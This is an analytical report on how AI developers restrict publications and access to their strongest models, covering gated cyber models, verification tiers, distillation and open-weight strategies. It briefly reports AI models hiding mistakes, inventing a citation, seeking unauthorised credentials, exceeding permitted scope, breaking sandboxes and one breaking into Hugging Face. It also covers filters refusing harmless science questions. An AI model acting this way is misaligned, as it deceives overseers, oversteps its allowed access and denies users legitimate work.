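Companies also have scientific reasons to work on mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that companies see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. That would explain why OpenAI tests its models on open problems, but not why it published hundreds of solutions on one day.

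Some mathematicians objected to the scale of the release. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. A mathematician quoted by Information Age said one of the papers was so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

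Anthropic's interpretability papers, which study how a model's internal parts produce its answers, give other researchers more to work with. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers reported finding millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and described their method. Other laboratories can use the method on their own models, and academics can use it on open-weight ones. But outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude without its weights, and the method helps people understand a model more than it helps them train a cheaper one.

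Like system cards, some company reports contain facts about models that would not help a competitor much. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Its models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, invented a citation and looked for credentials they were not authorised to use. The same week Anthropic disclosed that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development.

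### Measuring a shift in what developers publish

The examples suggest that developers now prefer to publish safety findings, policy research and impressive results over methods that rivals could use. The paper counts neither confirm nor rule this out. In Strauss and colleagues' data, which run to March 2025, safety and reliability accounted for 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of university papers. Google DeepMind wrote 63 percent of the company papers, so the 16 percent mostly reflects Google's work.

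Companies narrowed their safety research, concentrating on testing and alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) and paying less attention to bias. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with risks in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medicine. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, fear of lawsuits and a belief among some researchers that future catastrophic risks matter most. But universities, which have no products to protect and lack the companies' data on how people use the models, devoted only 6 percent of their papers to the same subjects. The low shares are therefore weak evidence that companies suppressed such work.

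Papers are also hard to sort by topic. The OpenAI paper on following instructions would usually count as alignment research, yet it described a technique that helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. The boundaries of "safety" are uncertain too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, based on their titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition and a language model to sort the papers, and found 383 from five companies.

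A better test would classify each publication by what a competitor could do with it. Researchers would collect a developer's papers, posts and code for each year, remove names and dates, and ask two experts whether each item contained enough detail to improve another company's model or make it cheaper. The invented figures below show why the result could differ from a simple count.

| Type of publication | 2021 | 2026 |
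|---|---|---|
| Training methods that rivals could reuse | 20 | 5 |
| Safety and testing | 15 | 35 |
| Policy and economics | 5 | 10 |
| Showcase results | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 100 |

The total rises by 150 percent, while the number of reusable methods falls by 75 percent. Researchers could also detect embargoes like DeepMind's by measuring the delay between a method's first use in a commercial model and its publication, but the developer would have to disclose when it first used the method.

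Publication counts cannot show how much research a company keeps secret. If a developer publishes 20 reusable methods every year while its research staff grows tenfold, it may be publishing a much smaller share of its discoveries, or the new staff may be working on products. Internal records of how many proposed papers the company approved, delayed or refused would distinguish these explanations, but no frontier developer appears to publish such records.

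## Terms of access to the strongest models

A developer that keeps its methods secret can still sell the finished model to everyone. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited who could use at least one of their strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they did this mainly because their models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they could help criminals as well as defenders.

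### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to match these abilities soon and wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first.

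Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

Several of these partners run much of the world's software. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing or resell its models, so the list could look like a selection of its best business contacts. However, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and a developer trying to keep its best model from rivals would probably not have started with them.

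On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Choosing users by how much harm an attack on them could cause favours large organisations, even if their spending plays no part.

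### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and, like the later 5.2 pair, are one model with different safeguards. In Fable, automated filters check each request and pass risky ones to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they acted in less than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacked some of these filters, went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

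The two June statements are compatible if Anthropic lacked a precise filter and decided a crude one would do for now. Commercial pressure may also have shortened the wait. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Anthropic could not earn much from a model that only 200 organisations could use.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the filters' refusals of harmless science questions among the main complaints about Fable 5, along with its price and Anthropic's policy of keeping users' data for 30 days. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

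Anthropic loosened the filters twice. In September, with Fable 5.1, it promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity for some users. In November, with Fable 5.2, it recorded about 40 percent fewer again in biology and 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two sets of figures are comparable, interventions fell in five months by about 91 percent in biology (1 − 0.15 × 0.60) and 84 percent in cybersecurity (1 − 0.40 × 0.40).

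Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. Either better filters or a greater willingness to accept risk to keep customers would produce this pattern. Outsiders could tell the two apart if they knew how many harmful requests got through each version.

Access to Mythos narrowed before it widened. After US export restrictions halted both models in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organisations at first, tbreak reported. Foreign partners that had used Mythos Preview in the spring therefore had no assured access to its successors in the summer. The government's intervention explains that change better than customers' wishes or the state of Anthropic's filters.

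Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a wider access route that the company opened on 6 October. Members can use recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity filters. Existing Glasswing partners moved to the highest tier.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
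| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

A separate programme covers life scientists. The cybersecurity tiers leave the biology filters in place, so a security firm cannot use its approval to ask about pathogens.

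### Restricted models at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026 after tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days later, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, a programme that gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. The Daybreak Blue tier offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

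When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, it reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. Early users included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers within weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest risk level, and rated the model's predecessor "High".

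OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted scope in 0.07 percent of graded test runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. That improvement would help justify the plan to widen access, but OpenAI ran the tests itself.

Many smaller organisations will use these models only through a supplier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 major security vendors, which can build the models into products they already sell. OpenAI reaches more defenders this way and gains a sales channel.

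Google, too, restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

Some security researchers think such limits do more harm than good. They told TechCrunch that the restrictions remaining in Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This objection grows stronger as other companies catch up. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so restricting that model could give defenders only a limited head start.

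### Separating safety from commerce

Concern about misuse and commercial interest can both lead a company to restrict a model, but they should lead to different terms.

| Question | If the motive is preventing misuse | If the motive is commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities does the developer hold back? | Those that could cause serious harm | Those that help rivals or that customers will pay extra for |
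| Does a customer's spending matter? | No, only its purpose and security | Yes, large customers get in sooner or on better terms |
| Can academics apply? | Yes, if they pass the same checks | Seldom, since they spend little |
| When does access widen? | When safeguards improve | When rivals catch up or demand is strong |

The restrictions mostly fit the explanation that the companies want to prevent misuse. Both mainly restrict abilities in cybersecurity, and Anthropic also restricts some in biology. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so Anthropic does not charge approved users extra for the abilities it keeps from others. The price of $40 per million output tokens is 68 percent below what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

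One restriction in the November models is harder to classify as a safety measure or a commercial one. During training, Anthropic limited the models' gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models and writing efficient code for AI chips. Help Net Security reports that the models perform about as well in these areas as the older Opus 5.5. The limit is consistent with the call by Anthropic's chief executive in September for the industry to slow down, but it also denies rivals a tool for catching up. Verified Mythos customers cannot buy the missing skills either, because both versions share the same training. Anthropic's own researchers would also lack these skills if they used this model, but the commercial explanation would be much stronger if the company kept an unrestricted version for itself.

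Spending somewhat affects the terms of access. Claude Enterprise customers are exempt from verification, but only for Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. The exemption is defensible on safety grounds because misuse is less likely in a scanning product than in an open conversation, but a small firm that wants Claude Security must still buy the Claude Enterprise plan. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are testing a system that runs Anthropic's safety monitoring on data in the customer's own storage, so the 30-day retention rule does not apply to them.

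However, OpenAI has a $1 billion programme to subsidise Daybreak for government agencies and essential services with little money, and Anthropic gave credits to its first partners. Free credits can also win customers who later pay.

Academics can apply for access, which is hard to explain by commercial motives. A university can apply for any of Anthropic's tiers as an organisation, and an independent researcher on a $20-a-month subscription can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access requires more, and Anthropic asks applicants for evidence under four headings: in-house red teams, security firms, smaller testing firms and government teams. None of these describes a university laboratory that studies attack methods, so one may find it hard to qualify.

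Anthropic widened access as it improved its filters, but also as OpenAI prepared competing models, so the timing does not show whether better filters or competition prompted the change. The two companies released their latest cybersecurity models four days apart in November.

### Refusing to supply rivals

Companies have sometimes lost access because of who owned them or was expected to buy them. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

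OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition bought the company instead, and Claude returned to the product. Windsurf's users and their use of Claude had barely changed in those weeks, so misuse cannot explain the cut in access. The shortage of computing is also a weak explanation, since it was unlikely to have eased at just that time.

Two months after cutting off Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, *Wired* reported. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tool, but that it would still let OpenAI use Claude to compare models and test safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry.

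OpenAI used the same reasoning against a customer in August 2026. After SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. The decision reduced what a rival could sell, but Cursor's customers could still reach OpenAI's models through other tools.

These cases are the clearest evidence that commerce limits access, though they concern competitors rather than the wishes of business customers. They also add to concentration. An independent application that offers several developers' models makes it easy to switch between them, but when one developer buys the application, the others have a reason to withdraw their models. If they do, its customers have fewer models to choose from.

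In their standard terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. The ban applies to academics as well as companies. Stanford researchers limited their imitation model Alpaca to non-commercial research, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

### Distillation as a reason for secrecy

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

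The case shows why distillation is attractive. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, 16 million answers would contain 32 billion tokens. At the $25 per million that Anthropic then charged for output from its Opus models, they would cost $800,000. Experiments and training at the frontier cost billions, so a rival could save a great deal even if distillation replaced only a small part of that work.

The figures come from Anthropic alone, and it has an interest in stricter controls on Chinese competitors. DeepSeek's campaign of 150,000 exchanges was probably too small to account for much of its models' ability, but MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a real difference.

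Fear of distillation has since led Anthropic to change the product for all users. VKTR reported that Fable 5 sent some suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, as it did with questions about weapons. Anthropic says the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

Reasoning models are particularly exposed to copying, because another developer can train a model on the intermediate steps they write out. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of these steps, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of deception. The wish to monitor justifies leaving the raw text unedited and hiding it from users, who might find it offensive, but it does not explain why OpenAI would also withhold the text from safety researchers.

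Anthropic moved the same way more gradually. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in February 2025 but began summarising long passages with the Claude 4 models in May. Customers who needed the full text could contact its sales staff. That exception would make sense if Anthropic was worried about distillation, but it helped businesses with an account manager more than it helped students.

The aim of preventing distillation therefore explains some restrictions that the aim of preventing misuse does not, such as hiding a model's reasoning and banning suspicious accounts. It does not explain why a developer would refuse Mythos to a vetted hospital or cut off a coding tool because its owner has changed.

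### What independent researchers can still do

Anyone with a paid account can test the public models, and the two leading developers help some researchers with the cost. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic has given free credits for work on AI safety and alignment.

Such sums buy little use of the strongest models. Suppose a researcher puts 10,000 questions to Claude Fable 5.2 five times each, because its answers vary, and the average answer is 2,000 tokens long. The output alone is 100 million tokens and costs $4,000, so a $1,000 grant would cover a quarter of that. At Mythos Preview's price, the same output would have cost $12,500.

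Filters also complicate research on risky subjects. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A researcher who overlooks the switch would attribute an older model's answer to Fable. The filters have little effect on ordinary scientific work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific computing tasks, and Mythos 5.2, which lacks the filters, scored 75.3 percent.

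Outsiders have trouble checking the cybersecurity claims that justify the restrictions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, but only approved users can try to repeat the result. Claims for GPT-6 Cyber also had little independent verification at its release. However, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, which makes Anthropic's risk assessment more credible.

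Researchers also need old models to repeat experiments that used them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that writes code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about 100 papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers keep access through its research programme.

Anthropic went further in November 2025 and promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It then kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026. Preserving the weights means Anthropic could bring a model back, but a researcher who wants to repeat a study on another retired Claude model still depends on the company to offer it.

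Usage rules can also deter research. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' bans on misuse also discourage people who test for faults in good faith, because they risk losing their accounts or being sued. They cited the artist Reid Southen, whose accounts Midjourney suspended while he was investigating whether its image generator copied film stills. More than 300 people signed an accompanying open letter asking companies to promise not to sue or suspend such researchers, and to let independent reviewers handle applications for access.

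Anthropic's verification programme gives security researchers some of the permission that the letter sought, but the company reviews the applications itself and so decides who may study its own models, apart from the government's part in the highest tier. Anthropic also reserves "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

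## Comparisons across developers and over time

OpenAI began withholding models and methods years before businesses paid it much, so revenue it was already earning from them cannot have started its secrecy. In late 2026, developers that charge for access to a leading model mostly keep its weights private, while those that make their money in other ways often publish theirs. What a developer sells therefore predicts its openness better than whether it sells to businesses.

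### OpenAI became secretive before it earned much

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model, the training data or the training code. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

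OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that researchers could look for harm before each step. The versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The delay gave limited protection, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI had no product to protect when it held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, though some critics accused it of seeking publicity. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington had even less to sell, and they also held back the largest versions of GROVER, their own text generator, at first. Concern about misuse therefore explains these early restrictions better than commercial interest does.

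OpenAI first cited money as a reason for withholding model weights in June 2020, when it started selling access to GPT-3 through an API. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and that an API let it cut off customers who misused the model. This is the best evidence from OpenAI's early history for the claim that revenue reduces openness, though OpenAI still published GPT-3's size and the mix of its training data.

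OpenAI stopped disclosing its models' size and training details in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, and cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023) that the secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable (*With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*).

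OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's size and how it had chosen the web pages for training, but withheld the model. It later sold access to GPT-4 to subscribers and businesses while withholding details of how it had built the model, including its size. Misuse is a poor explanation for withholding those details, because a spammer can use GPT-4 without knowing them.

| Release | What OpenAI kept back | OpenAI's revenue around that time |
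|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full model, data, training code | No product on sale |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Weights | First paid API |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Weights, size, hardware, computing, data, method | $28 million in 2022 |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Training data | Run rate of about $10 billion |

OpenAI had $28 million in revenue in 2022, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024), and lost about $540 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 developing ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). Revenue therefore covered roughly 5 percent of its costs (28 ÷ 568) in the year before it published the GPT-4 report.

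By August 2023, OpenAI was reportedly earning about $80 million a month (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*), 34 times its monthly average in 2022. OpenAI expected $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024, including $2.7 billion (73 percent) from ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2024). Some ChatGPT customers were companies, so the consumer share was probably somewhat lower.

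This order of events contradicts the idea that large business customers made OpenAI secretive, but the prospect of such customers could still have done so. Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI and was already running its Bing search engine on GPT-4. An investor that plans to sell a model has the same interest as its developer in keeping rivals from copying it.

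### Google and Anthropic at the same time

Google reduced its disclosures at almost the same time as OpenAI. In April 2022 it published the size of its PaLM model, 540 billion parameters, and the amount of text and computing used to train it. In May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report, it withheld the size and design of PaLM 2. The arrival of ChatGPT, a close rival to Google's search engine, can explain this difference, but a change in Google's customers cannot, because the company earned most of its money from advertising in both years.

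Anthropic has never published the weights or size of a Claude model, even when its revenue was small ($41 million recognised in 2023). In March 2023 it said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It may also have wanted to protect its methods, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

By mid-2023, all three companies were withholding basic facts about their main models, although their funding differed. One relied on advertising, one mostly on investors and a new chatbot, and one almost entirely on investors. Rivalry fits this pattern better than revenue from business customers does.

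### Ten developers in late 2026

The table compares developers by their main source of money, their release policy and what they disclose about how they built their models.

| Developer | Main source of money | Weights | Disclosure about how it built the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses, mostly paying by use | Closed | Broad categories of data |
| OpenAI | Chatbot users and businesses | Closed, except gpt-oss | Broad categories of data; also size and computing for gpt-oss |
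| Google | Advertising | Closed, except the smaller Gemma models | Little for Gemini; size and design for Gemma |
| Meta | Advertising | Open since October 2026 | Size |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, and API sales | Open | Design, training method and computing |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Mostly open | Size and design |
| Moonshot | Investors, subscriptions and API sales | Open | Size and design |
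| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances and cars | Open | Size and design |
| Mistral | Businesses and governments | Some open, some closed | Size and design of its open models |
| IBM | Businesses and governments | Open | Data sources, design, computing and cost |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed and charge for access to models near the top of the rankings. Meta, Alibaba, Xiaomi and IBM publish weights and earn most of their money from other businesses. This supports a narrower version of the claim, that a developer closes its model when access to that model is what it sells.

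DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are exceptions to that rule, because they sell access to models whose weights anyone can download. All three trail the leaders in capability, as open-weight developers generally do. A company with a less capable model earns less from it, and may gain more from the attention and users that an open release brings.

### Meta opened, closed and reopened

Meta has changed its policy on openness twice, although advertising has funded its AI work throughout. From 2023 it published the weights of its Llama models, under licences that required the very largest companies to ask for permission. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also gave the commercial reason that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing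 Llama cost Meta little revenue.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing about the risks of very capable AI and the need to be careful about what Meta released. On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence team, without publishing the weights. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that the team had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI from scratch, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put its founder in charge. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced the change of strategy.

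Meta reversed course again in August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. Sada Elbalad's *ميتا تطلق Muse Glimmer نموذجاً مفتوح الأوزان للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the model's Apache 2.0 licence permits free commercial use. Meta attached tighter terms to the more valuable Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that it released on 15 October. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

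Zuckerberg's stated reason for returning to open releases is close to the claim at issue. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, and that power will shift towards those institutions if these laboratories lead. He wants to distribute AI widely so that individuals and institutions can check one another. But only four months before he published the essay, Meta released its best model as a closed product while relying on the same advertising business.

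Meta also has commercial reasons to open its models. If good models are cheap, Meta can put AI into its social networks without depending on a rival, and Google and OpenAI cannot charge as much for theirs. By August, Chinese start-ups had taken the lead in open-weight models and businesses were worried about their AI bills, which left an opening for a US supplier. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* cites two unnamed sources who said the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, which would make open releases easier.

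Some supporters of open AI distrust Meta's motives. One told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones, and that open-source AI needed support beyond corporate interests. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that, as a safeguard against commercial pressure, Meta has promised that its independent directors will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether releases meet them.

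Meta's two reversals are evidence against explaining openness only by a company's main source of money. Meta's competitive position explains them better. It closed its model when it hoped to rejoin the leaders, and reopened when it could instead lead among US open-weight developers. This explanation is after the fact, though, and staff changes or fear of misuse could also have influenced either decision.

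### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company disclosed their size and design and reported that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. It did not publish the training data.

OpenAI said it wanted people to be able to run and adapt its models on their own machines, and wanted widely used open models to come from the United States. It had delayed the release for further safety work. Its researchers found that the larger model did not reach the company's "High" risk level even after they tried training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

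Competition was an obvious commercial reason for OpenAI to release open-weight models. DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI's release also put its models on Amazon's cloud for the first time, where many businesses already kept their data.

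OpenAI gave up little revenue by publishing these weights. The larger model was roughly as capable as o4-mini, a small model OpenAI had sold since April, and OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI published the weights when its revenue was hundreds of times larger than in 2022, which contradicts a simple link between sales and secrecy. But it kept its most profitable model closed, which is consistent with the narrower version of the claim.

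### Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that a closed model provides only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that publishing helps attract talented staff. His hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek's work, so the company did not need to recover its costs from customers right away.

DeepSeek described its methods in more detail than most developers. Its report on its December 2024 model, V3, disclosed the model's design, the 2,048 chips used for training and the total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, but not the data sources.

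Alibaba and Xiaomi have different commercial reasons for releasing open models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a company that builds on its Qwen models may become a cloud customer. Xiaomi can use its MiMo models in its phones, appliances and cars, and it can let other companies download them because it makes its money from the devices. Both companies present their open releases as tools for developers to build on, which is compatible with these aims.

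Chinese developers also face obstacles that make open weights attractive. Many foreign businesses hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company, but they can run a downloaded model on their own servers. US export controls limit the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, but with open weights, other companies can run the model in their data centres for users the developer lacks the capacity to serve. The Chinese government also encourages open-source AI.

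Some customers choose open-weight models because closed ones refuse their requests. When one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic impose to prevent misuse can increase demand for models without them.

Publishing weights does not give everyone practical access, and most users of the largest open models will still pay a company to run them. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open needs about 816 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need six of them.

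The Chinese developers face fierce competition and still publish, which is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always produces secrecy. Their example is weaker evidence about how business customers affect a leading company, because none of them had sales comparable to Anthropic's to lose.

### Mistral and IBM

Mistral and IBM sell mainly to businesses and governments but still publish model weights, so they are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that having such customers makes developers secretive.

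Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, released its first model under a licence that allowed any use. It argued that open development was the best protection against censorship and bias. It also has a commercial reason to share its models' weights. Banks, armies and public agencies pay partly for access to the weights, which lets them run the models in their own data centres without sending documents to a US company.

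But Mistral, like Meta, has changed its policy on releasing weights while its main source of revenue stayed the same. In February 2024 it kept the weights of Mistral Large, then its best model, private and sold access through Microsoft's cloud. In December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under a licence as permissive as the one it first used. Its customers were mainly businesses in both years.

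IBM releases its Granite models under the same permissive licence. In December 2023 it founded the AI Alliance with Meta and other organisations, arguing that open innovation makes AI safer and spreads its benefits more widely. IBM's commercial reason for openness is similar to that of its Red Hat business, which earns money by supporting software that anyone can download. It sells consulting and management tools to companies that use Granite, and promises to protect them against copyright claims over the models. That promise is less expensive to make if IBM knows and documents its data sources, which helps explain why it topped the transparency index.

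Mistral is a closer comparison for the leading developers than IBM, whose Granite is not a frontier model, but Mistral is also far behind them. Together, the two companies show that selling to businesses and governments is compatible with open weights and that some of these customers prefer them, but not how Anthropic would behave with fewer business customers.

### Who pays for openness

Some organisations' main purpose is to support openness, but their money often comes from companies with a stake in AI. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models as well as the final weights, so other researchers can trace an answer back to the data or repeat the training, which they could not do with the weights alone. The institute's stated aim is to make AI a science that anyone can study.

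Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in 2014 and paid for its early work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised it $152 million for open models for scientists, the largest public commitment to fully open models in the United States. Nvidia would supply $77 million, about half of the total.

Nvidia also builds open models, and has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Nvidia says it wants to broaden access to AI, but it also has a commercial reason, since anyone who runs a model needs chips and Nvidia supplies most data-centre chips for AI. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit from closed models too.

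On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* puts the price at $11.9 billion plus about $1 billion in shares to keep staff. The deal still needed regulators' approval then, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date, so Nvidia does not yet appear to own the platform.

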